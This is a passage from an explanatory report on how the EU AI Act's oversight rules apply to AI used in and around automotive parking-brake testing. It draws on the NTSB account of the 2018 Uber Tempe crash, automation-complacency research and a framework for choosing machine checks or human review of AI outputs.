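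The duties that start on 2 August 2028 apply to an infusion pump model already on sale by then only if its design later changes significantly. A pump first sold in July 2028 could therefore stay on sale unchanged for years without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The Mondaq update calls the position of public authorities unclear, but the official text gives this date. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where it will limit some requirements, possibly including Article 14, because a Section A product law already gives equivalent protection.

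The four cases below show how the rules apply to AI in and around a parking brake. Article 14 probably does not bind anyone directly in any of them.

| AI system | Is it a safety component? | Is it high-risk? | How oversight duties would arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the brake controller | Clearly | Clearly | Vehicle type-approval rules |
| Guarding people at a test rig | Clearly | Probably | Machinery Regulation |
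| Drafting or judging tests in the laboratory | Probably not | Probably not | Not under the AI Act |
| Deciding whether a brake caliper ships | Arguable | Probably not | Machinery Regulation, if at all |

### AI inside the brake controller

Suppose the brake's controller used a trained model to detect that a parked car had begun to roll, and then clamped the brake harder. The model's purpose would be to prevent a rollaway, which is a safety function. It would also meet the failure test, because a false detection could close the brake on a motorway. Similarly, the European Commission's draft guidelines treat lane assistance as a safety component even if it is meant only to improve the driver's experience, because an unexpected steering movement could cause a collision. Cars also need type approval, so the outside assessment condition is met.

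The law is therefore clear that this AI is high-risk and that Article 14 does not directly bind the carmaker. Other articles of the Act require the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts new rules under vehicle law. This duty is looser than the one for machinery, and the 2026 regulation sets no deadline for it.

The writers of those rules will find the stop duty difficult to apply to a brake. Article 14 calls for a system to halt in a safe state, but the safe state of a parking brake depends on where the car is. A driver also has no time to review a decision that takes a fraction of a second. The article requires the abilities it lists only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for other solutions, such as a controller that returns to fixed rules whenever the model is switched off.

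### AI that guards people at a test rig

An AI monitors the parking-brake rig through a camera and cuts the motor's power when it detects a hand near the caliper. The draft guidelines contain almost the same example, a computer vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a safe stop. The rig's AI is inside a product, the rig itself, and does not test anything, although it is in a test laboratory.

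A motor-driven rig is normally machinery under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, even if the company builds it for its own use. But the regulation excludes machinery specially built for research and for temporary use in laboratories. An engineer could plausibly claim this exclusion for a rig that will run for a few weeks to try out an idea, but the claim would be weak for a rig that runs release tests every night for years.

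Whether the guard needs an outside assessment is also arguable. According to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the Machinery Regulation, outside assessment is compulsory for machine-learning safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers a guard that keeps learning in use, but most companies would freeze the model after training. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial site, argues that the phrase also covers behaviour learned in training. The regulation's general principles on risk assessment, as IBF Solutions quotes them, refer to hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its lifecycle. That wording fits a system that changes after sale better than a frozen one.

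Under the Commission's draft guidelines, products on another list in the Machinery Regulation can also be high-risk. This list includes protective devices that detect people, and makers of the listed products can avoid an outside assessor only by applying harmonised standards. The draft treats these products as meeting the condition of outside assessment even if the maker uses the internal procedure, because a maker's choice of procedure should not determine how the law classifies the risk. The 2026 regulation is compatible with this reading, since it lets makers of high-risk products keep using the internal procedure where their product law allows it. A frozen guard is therefore probably high-risk too, and the new machinery requirements should cover it by August 2028.

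If a technician can override the guard's output when it detects a hand, this creates the danger that the guard should prevent. A sensible design lets a person stop the rig at any time, but lets nobody restart it while the guard detects someone inside.

It is less clear whether the AI agent that operates the rig is high-risk. If it is part of the rig's control system and a wrong command could crush a hand, it is arguably a safety component under the failure test. However, the European Commission draft requires more than a theoretical possibility of failure, and the failure has to endanger someone in the context of the product. If a guard switch cuts the motor's power regardless of the agent's commands, a wrong command should not injure anyone. Engineers need this interlock anyway, and it also makes the agent less likely to be high-risk.

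### AI that drafts or judges tests in the laboratory

The definition of a safety component covers "a component of a product or of an AI system", and the draft guidelines describe it as something that is, or is meant to be, part of a regulated product. An agent that writes brake tests or judges the recordings is not part of the brake, and it stays in the laboratory when the car is sold. On this reading, the agent is not high-risk, so Article 14 does not apply to it.

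There are three arguments against this reading:

- A wrong "pass" can put a dangerous brake on the road, and the draft guidelines count false negatives as failures.
- The 2026 regulation provides that AI systems whose failure would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components", without repeating that they must be parts of a product.
- The draft lists the supervision of another system that performs a safety function as a safety function in itself.

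None of these is strong enough to bring the agent into the high-risk class. The supervision in the draft's example happens in real time, through sensors, while the test agent finishes its work before anyone drives the car. The sentence on AI systems whose failure endangers people begins "Notwithstanding paragraph 1a", which suggests that it only limits the exclusions in that paragraph. If it replaced the definition, any AI tool engineers use to design a regulated product could become a safety component. The EU is unlikely to have intended that result, since it changed the definition because the earlier version risked extending the high-risk class too far.

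The Act's separate list of sensitive uses does not mention product testing, but it covers AI that monitors and evaluates workers. A company could therefore make the system high-risk by using the agent's logs to rate its test engineers.

A supplier's documents may also make a system high-risk. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, an AI system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, because its intended purpose then includes those uses. A carmaker could therefore be the deployer of a high-risk system even if it uses the system only to draft tests. The final guidelines may clarify this. In the meantime, a carmaker can ask its supplier which uses the documents exclude. A carmaker may also become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow, if it takes a general vision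 model that reads dashboard lamps and uses it to protect people at the rig.

The Act's AI literacy duty applies to the laboratory whether or not its AI is high-risk. Providers and deployers must take measures to support the AI literacy of staff who use their systems, taking into account the staff's training and the context of use. The 2026 regulation lightened this duty, and companies do not have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level of literacy. Otherwise, the requirements for checking the agent's work come from each industry's standards and approval rules.

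### AI that decides whether a safety part ships

At the end of a production line, an AI examines pictures of brake calipers and scraps the cracked ones. The rest go to the car factory without a person looking at them. The company could not use the exclusion for non-safety aspects of quality control, because a crack can make a brake fail. The exclusion would clearly apply if the AI looked only for scratches in the paint.

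Even without the exclusion, the AI is a safety component only if it is part of a product. It is part of the inspection machine, which is probably machinery, and not part of the caliper or the car. Its failure endangers the car's occupants rather than the machine's users. The definition does not limit whose safety counts, so a lawyer could argue that the AI is a safety component of the inspection machine. The Commission's draft supports the opposite conclusion because it looks at the hazards associated with the product, which for an inspection machine include trapped fingers and electric shocks.

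Even if the argument succeeded, the machine would normally need no outside assessment, because the Machinery Regulation requires one only for listed categories, and an ordinary inspection machine does not obviously belong to any of them. If a machine did belong to one, its oversight duties would come from the new machinery requirements, not from Article 14.

An AI that inspects brake calipers and can ship cracked ones without a human check is therefore probably outside the high-risk class, although it could cause as much harm as an AI inside the brake. Under the FDA's reasoning on medical devices, the inspection AI would pose a high process risk. EU law still requires the carmaker to ensure that the calipers are sound, but the AI Act gives it little guidance on how to oversee the AI that inspects them.

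### The exemption for research and testing

Two exemptions in the Act might seem to cover a test laboratory. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, one covers AI specifically developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing or development activity "regarding AI systems or AI models" before they go on sale or into service.

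The exemption for scientific research hardly fits release tests on a brake, because those tests are meant to determine whether a product is ready. The Act's preamble, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, treats product-oriented research and testing separately from scientific research. The exemption is also a poor fit for a general-purpose model, which is not developed specifically for science.

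The exemption for testing does not clearly cover the use of AI to test other things. Testing an ordinary parking brake is not an activity regarding AI systems, because the brake contains no AI. The agent that runs the tests is an AI system, but the laboratory already uses it as a tool. Under the Act, "putting into service" includes supplying a system for the provider's own use, so an agent that a carmaker builds for itself is in service once its engineers rely on it.

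*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examines the same question for AI companies that use their own models internally. Pistillo, who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, concludes that the Act arguably covers internal use unless that use is solely for scientific research, and arguably does not cover work done before internal use begins, but calls the matter an open question.

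The law is less clear if the product under test contains AI, as a driver-assistance system does. The exemption covers the carmaker's testing of that system before sale. A broad reading would extend it to every tool used in that testing, including the AI agent. On that reading, the Act would not apply to the guard at the rig while the rig tested a driver-assistance computer, but would apply when the rig tested a plain brake, although the technician's hand is at the same risk both times. It makes more sense to ask separately whether each AI system is still under development or already in use.

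The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment. It covers a hardware-in-the-loop test of an AI brake controller but not a drive on a public road. Whether it covers a test on a private track is arguable.

Regulation 2026/1744 added Article 60a to the Act to cover road tests of high-risk AI in cars. Member states may allow such tests, but must first adopt a framework for them and notify the Commission. The company has to agree a test plan with the authority. The framework must also include most of the Act's conditions for other real-world tests, such as oversight by suitably qualified people with the necessary training and authority. It may omit the condition that people can reverse and disregard the AI's decisions, which an AI that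 brakes a moving car could hardly meet. These conditions apply to the AI in the car, not to an AI agent that analyses the recordings afterwards.

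## When human review works and when a machine check is better

The EU's conditions for road tests of high-risk AI in cars include supervision by a qualified person. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had a trained person at the wheel on 18 March 2018, when one of its automated test cars killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The AI was the product under test, but the person in the driver's seat had much the same job as a technician who supervises an AI agent on a test bench. Both have to watch a machine that usually works and step in when it fails.

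### The Tempe test drive

In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

| Time before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards a personal phone |
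| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looks down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Switches between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Looks down |
| 1.5 s | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Looks down |
| 1.2 s | Recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about 1 s before impact |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looks at the road |
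| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Steers left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber had designed the system to hold back braking for one second because a false alarm could otherwise make the car brake violently. The operator was supposed to take over during that second. But the system gave no signal when the second began, and the alert at the end came too late for the operator to act on.

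An attentive driver would still have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to react, according to the NTSB. The operator was streaming a television show on the phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. One glance, on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap, lasted 26.5 seconds. The operator told investigators that the car's tablet had needed attention just before the crash, but the tablet's log recorded no interaction.

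Lack of training does not explain this. The operator had completed a three-week course that used motorised dummies as pedestrians, had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and had received a reward for good performance a few months earlier.

Until autumn 2017 Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other noted unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made notes easier to enter, gave both tasks to one person, and used the change to put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had to look away from the road to make notes and had no colleague beside them to notice if they were using a phone.

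Uber also had a camera pointed at each operator, but supervisors rarely watched the video. The company caught 18 operators using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, mostly because someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed video of the operator in the Tempe crash.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. Contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators and its lack of measures against automation complacency, which is the tendency to watch an automated system less carefully because it rarely fails. The agency also considered how well people monitor automation for failures and concluded that "humans are very poor at this task".

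A machine safeguard could probably have prevented the death. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking in autonomous mode because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritize competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

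After the crash, Uber fixed the interference problem and kept Volvo's system on. It also put a second person back in the car, limited drivers to four hours at the wheel per shift, and installed a camera that sounds a chime if the driver looks away for several seconds. Before the crash, the company had relied on a person to cover known weaknesses in the driving system but had removed much of what might have helped that person do it.

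### What research on supervising automation found

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of people working with automated systems and decision aids. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, as they do when an engineer reviews test results between meetings. According to Tan's summary of the paper, complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, and training alone does not prevent the errors that automation bias produces.

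Those errors take two forms. In an error of omission, a person overlooks a problem because the machine did not report it. For example, a reviewer might miss a parking-brake failure in a recording that an AI judge passed. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by replacing a good caliper because the AI wrongly identified it as faulty.

The NTSB, citing older research, adds that people are worse at detecting failures when a system rarely fails. As a result, reviewed verdicts can improve less than the AI judge itself does. Suppose one agent gives a wrong verdict in 10% of cases and the engineer catches 80% of these errors, so 2% of verdicts are still wrong after review. A better agent is wrong in 1% of cases, but the engineer rarely finds an error and now catches only 20% of them, which leaves 0.8% wrong. The agent's error rate has fallen by a factor of 10, but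 the error rate after review has fallen only by a factor of 2.5.

These studies come from settings such as air traffic control and simulated industrial monitoring. Their error rates do not apply to engineers, but their account of attention probably does, because the mechanism does not depend on the subject matter.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested whether an AI is easier to check when it explains its verdicts. The study recruited 1,626 people online, without selecting for engineers. They decided whether beer and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. The researchers picked examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer with its stated confidence, and some also saw an explanation.

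People were more accurate with the AI's advice. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time, the AI alone 84%, and people who saw the AI's answer and confidence 89%. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further on any task. They tended to raise it when the AI was right and lower it when the AI was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. On the book reviews, however, one type of explanation improved accuracy even when the AI was wrong, perhaps because people could easily recognise most of its mistakes there.

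On the beer reviews, 70% of participants who received explanations written by a person and adapted to the AI's confidence called the assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the confidence, but the first group was not significantly more accurate. A company that asks its engineers whether an AI's explanations help them review test results could therefore get a misleading answer.

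Bansal and colleagues also collected earlier experiments in which the AI was much better than the people. The table shows three of these experiments alongside the team's own beer-review task.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Predicting a person's income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Predicting nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |
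| Judging beer reviews | 82% | 84% | 89% |

In the first three rows, adding a person made the answers worse because people overruled the AI when it was right. In safety testing, a company can avoid this by letting engineers change the AI's pass to a fail freely, but requiring new evidence, such as a repeated run or a proven fault in the test, to change a fail to a pass. An engineer acting on judgment alone can then cause extra false alarms but cannot let through a defect that the AI caught. A careless review under this rule adds nothing, and it does harm only if the company drops other safeguards because it believes someone is checking.

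### Conditions for a useful review

A reviewer needs enough time for each item. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study took about 17 seconds to judge a short product review. At that pace, 2,000 verdicts would take more than nine hours, and a recording of a brake motor's current deserves more thought than a product review.

Reviewers also need to be competent in the things that the AI gets wrong. People improved on the AI in the beer-review task because it made some mistakes that most people would not make. An engineer who knows that a colleague rewired the bench yesterday can question a recording that looks normal to the agent. Engineers can add little if they know only what is in the agent's report.

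The reviewer must also be able to see the raw measurements, preferably before the AI's verdict. Tan lists judging before reading the AI's advice as one possible safeguard against anchoring, the tendency of a suggestion to influence later judgement. On a brake project, the software could show the engineer the motor-current trace and ask for a verdict before displaying the AI's.

Reviewers need a realistic way to use their authority to reject a result. Since the Tempe crash, Uber has let any employee of its test division report a safety concern and ask for a halt to testing, and has moved its operational safety and training teams out of the department that runs the tests. A test engineer has much less freedom to reject a result if the manager responsible for the delivery date has to approve the rejection.

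Reviewers also need a manageable workload, which a company can test by planting errors. Suppose it mixes 60 recordings of failures, each falsely marked "pass", into the verdicts that engineers review. If they catch 54, their detection rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 80% to 95%. If the rate falls when the daily number of verdicts doubles, the doubled workload is too high. Planted errors also make failures less rare, which should help to keep reviewers alert, but if engineers learn to recognise them, the measured detection rate will be too high.

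Another remedy is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. Experiments have found that this helps, and *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* presents a computer model of human performance that reproduces the benefit. On the brake project, engineers could judge fifty recordings a week without seeing an AI verdict. Their judgments would also give the company new reference answers for checking the AI.

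### Choosing a check for each piece of work

Some work can't meet these conditions, however well a company organises it. A short program can compare 2,000 current traces with a threshold more reliably than anyone can. Tan's framework therefore assigns a form of checking to each piece of work instead of to a whole project. Engineers go down the list below and stop at the first row that fits.

| Arrangement | When it fits | What it guarantees |
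|---|---|---|
| Established tool | A proven program already does the job, and AI would add nothing worth having | The result comes from that tool, used within its limits |
| No AI | AI cannot usefully contribute, or the rules do not permit it | No AI output enters the result |
| Human judgement with AI advice | AI can help, but its output may not become the result | A named person makes the decision, and the advice is labelled |
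| Deterministic check | The requirement exists as a written rule, and a reliable program can test it | Everything accepted satisfies the written rule |
| Statistically calibrated gate | The rule exists, but only an expert or a costly calculation can apply it, and similar items keep recurring | At a stated confidence, errors among accepted items stay below a limit |
| Human acceptance of an AI draft | None of the above | Nothing goes out until a named person accepts it |

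The rows are not ranked by how useful their guarantees are. A deterministic check of a narrow rule can be less useful than a calibrated gate for a broad one, and the two rows that involve a person guarantee only who made the decision.

A deterministic check also needs evidence that the checking program works, and a plan for what happens when it rejects something. In the wing-spar trial, the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that generates the shape of a tapered aluminium beam. The model could not see the checker or the reference design. The checker ran the program, loaded the resulting shape afresh and measured its outlines, holes and stiffeners. Before the trial, Tan tested the checker on 32 cases, including deliberately damaged versions of the reference design, and it gave the expected answer each time. If the model had failed all three of its allowed attempts, an engineer would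 have had to write the program and pass the same check.

The AI's first attempt passed all 23 checks, so the trial never showed the checker rejecting a real mistake by the AI. The evidence that it would comes from the 32 earlier cases. Even if all 32 had been faulty designs, a checker that caught every one could still have a miss rate of about 9%.

Engineers calculate stress by dividing a part into small elements, and a trustworthy result should barely change when they make the elements smaller. Before the trial, Tan had set a 5% limit on that change. In one part of the beam, the peak stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change of 25.9% relative to the finer calculation. Both figures were well below the 469 megapascals at which the material yields, but the evaluation program returned "not converged" instead of a pass, and the question went to a person. The same program passed the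 buckling results, which had settled and met their limit.

A brake bench can use the same third answer, "unresolved." Suppose the motor's peak current may not exceed 40 amperes, and the instrument records 24 when it samples a thousand times a second and 30 when it samples ten thousand times. Both values are below the limit, but a faster instrument might find a higher peak. The program should report the result as unresolved, and an engineer should decide how to measure the peak properly.

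Of the 17 pieces of work in the trial, one had a deterministic check and six used established tools. A person accepted or rejected AI drafts in four and made the decision with AI advice in the other six. The framework has not had a demanding test. Tan wrote the criteria, ran the workflow once and served as the engineer who judged the unresolved results. Nobody compared the time or error rate with ordinary practice, and the trial did not use a calibrated gate.

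### Why a calibrated gate needs renewal after a model change

A calibrated gate suits a task that repeats thousands of times, such as reading the parking-brake lamp from camera images. The AI reads each image and scores its confidence. Engineers label a sample of images themselves and use them to choose a threshold above which the AI's readings are rarely wrong. The gate accepts readings above the threshold and sends the rest to a technician.

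Tan requires such a gate to meet two targets, a maximum error rate among accepted readings and a minimum share of readings accepted. Without the second target, a gate that accepted nothing would meet the first. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of accepted readings are wrong, engineers need 299 accepted readings without an error. If the gate accepts 80% of images, they have to label about 375 images to get that many. For an error rate of 0.1%, they need 2,995 accepted readings. The images must resemble those the gate will meet later, so 375 frames from one car on one evening are not enough.

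The result holds for one version of the model and one population of images. A new model can be better overall and still make the gate fail, as in this invented example with 1,000 images and the same threshold for both models.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong readings in total | 50 | 30 |
| Readings above the threshold | 800 | 950 |
| Wrong readings above the threshold | 4 | 19 |
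| Error rate among accepted readings | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The new model makes fewer mistakes, but more of them with high confidence. The old threshold therefore accepts almost five times as many wrong readings, so the company has to label new images and choose a new threshold. A new dashboard design has the same effect, although it changes the images instead of the model.

A deterministic check does not have this weakness. A program that correctly compares the motor current with a limit works the same way whichever model wrote the test sequence. A company that expects to change models several times a year has good reason to prefer deterministic checks wherever it can write the rule down, and to reserve calibrated gates for tasks that recur often enough to justify the labelling.

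A calibrated gate does not guarantee that any single reading is correct. If it accepts 1,600 lamp readings with an error rate just under 1%, as many as 16 could be wrong. That is tolerable if each fault would show up in many repetitions, but not if the release depends on one image.

### A parking-brake campaign

Suppose a team has to run 2,000 repetitions of parking-brake tests on a rig before a software release. It could divide the work as follows.

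| Piece of work | What the AI does | Who or what accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the hazards | Suggests driving situations that the team may have missed | The safety engineer decides |
| Drafting test sequences | Writes them from the regulation and the hazard list | A program rejects sequences without a link to a requirement or without a first case in which the brake must act; an engineer accepts the set as complete |
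| Keeping the sequence within the bench's limits | Nothing | The harness, through limits in code |
| Checking the wiring and the guard switch | Nothing | A technician |
| Judging the motor current | Nothing | A program with a fixed threshold and three answers: pass, fail and unresolved |
| Reading the dashboard lamp | Reads each image | A calibrated gate; a technician reads the rest |
| Explaining a failure | Proposes causes | The engineer decides |
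| Accepting the release | Compiles an index of the evidence | The named engineer signs |

A person decides the hazard ratings and the release, because both can be wrong in ways that no rule describes in advance. The threshold program already checks the motor current, so the AI has no part in it.

Dividing the work this way reduces how much people have to read. Suppose the threshold program returns 1,930 passes, 20 fails and 50 unresolved results, and the lamp gate accepts 1,600 readings. An engineer who spends ten minutes on each fail, each unresolved result and a random sample of 60 passes needs about 22 hours. A technician who spends 17 seconds on each of the other 400 lamp images needs about two hours. An engineer reading all 2,000 recordings at the same rate would need 333 hours.

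Sixty clean passes are compatible with an error rate of up to 5%, so the sample proves little about the threshold program. The sample is still useful because an engineer who looks at complete recordings may notice something that nobody thought to check.

Dividing the work can also leave gaps. Tan points out that when a reviewer looks only at what the automatic checks leave over, some things are checked by neither. On this rig, the program measures the motor current only while the speed signal is missing, and the engineer looks only at failed and unresolved results. If the brake button stops working for a minute after the signal returns, every repetition still passes, so the engineer doesn't review them. Before the campaign starts, someone has to compare the full list of requirements with all the checks, including the human ones.

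### When the written requirement is wrong

Critics of machine checks object that a check is only as good as the requirement it encodes, and Tan's trial supports them. The stress rule excluded a zone at the clamped end of the beam, where the calculation was likely to produce an artificial peak. But the peak that caused trouble appeared at the other end, where the load enters, which the rule did not exclude. The rule was incomplete even though Tan had approved it.

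The Tempe car had a gap of the same kind. Its software made no allowance for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk, so the car would have passed a check against that design. Yet Uber trained its operators to expect such pedestrians, and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely. Uber had not built this knowledge into the software, which monitored the road continuously, and relied on operators to react within a few seconds.

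Tan gives a formula that shows how much such gaps matter. It compares a gate with the process it replaces, such as a technician who reads every lamp image. The gain in the share of correct results is at least

P × (q − η − γ)

Here P is the share of items the gate accepts, q is the error rate the technician would have had on those items, and η is the gate's error rate against the written rule. The share of accepted items that satisfy the written rule but not the real requirement is γ. For example, a lamp may flash as the rule requires but be too dim to see in sunlight.

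Suppose the gate accepts 80% of the images, the technician would misjudge 2% of these, and the gate breaks the written rule in 0.5%. If the rule misses the real requirement in another 0.5%, the gate lowers the error rate across all images by at least 0.8 percentage points. If the rule misses it in 3%, the gate raises the error rate by between 0.8 and 1.2 points, however well the AI reads the images. The formula also assumes that the technician does as well on the rejected images as before. Hiding the AI's reading of those images from the technician helps with this.

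γ is hard to estimate because nobody can count the cases a rule's authors did not foresee. The formula still helps show where an engineer's time is most useful. In this example, halving η gains only 0.2 points, whereas correcting a rule that is wrong in 3% of cases gains 2.4.

A machine check can apply a faulty rule, which is a strong reason for people to examine the rule but a weak reason for them to examine every result. An engineer who compares 2,000 recordings with a faulty threshold repeats the fault every time, and also gets tired. Two engineers who separately derive the expected behaviour from Regulation 13-H and then compare answers are more likely to notice that the brake must hold a car facing down the slope as well as up. Drivers and rig operators should also be able to propose new requirements, since they are often the first to meet a case that the rules leave out.

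A team that changes a rule after seeing a result has to resist adjusting it until the result passes. Tan looked at the stress again after the trial and found that it changed by only about 0.2% in the middle of the beam. That suggested the peak was a local effect, but Tan left the verdict as it was. An improved rule would be a new version, fixed before the next run. On the brake project, changing a threshold also means judging the earlier results again. A program can do that overnight from the stored recordings, whereas engineers who had judged them by eye would have to start over.
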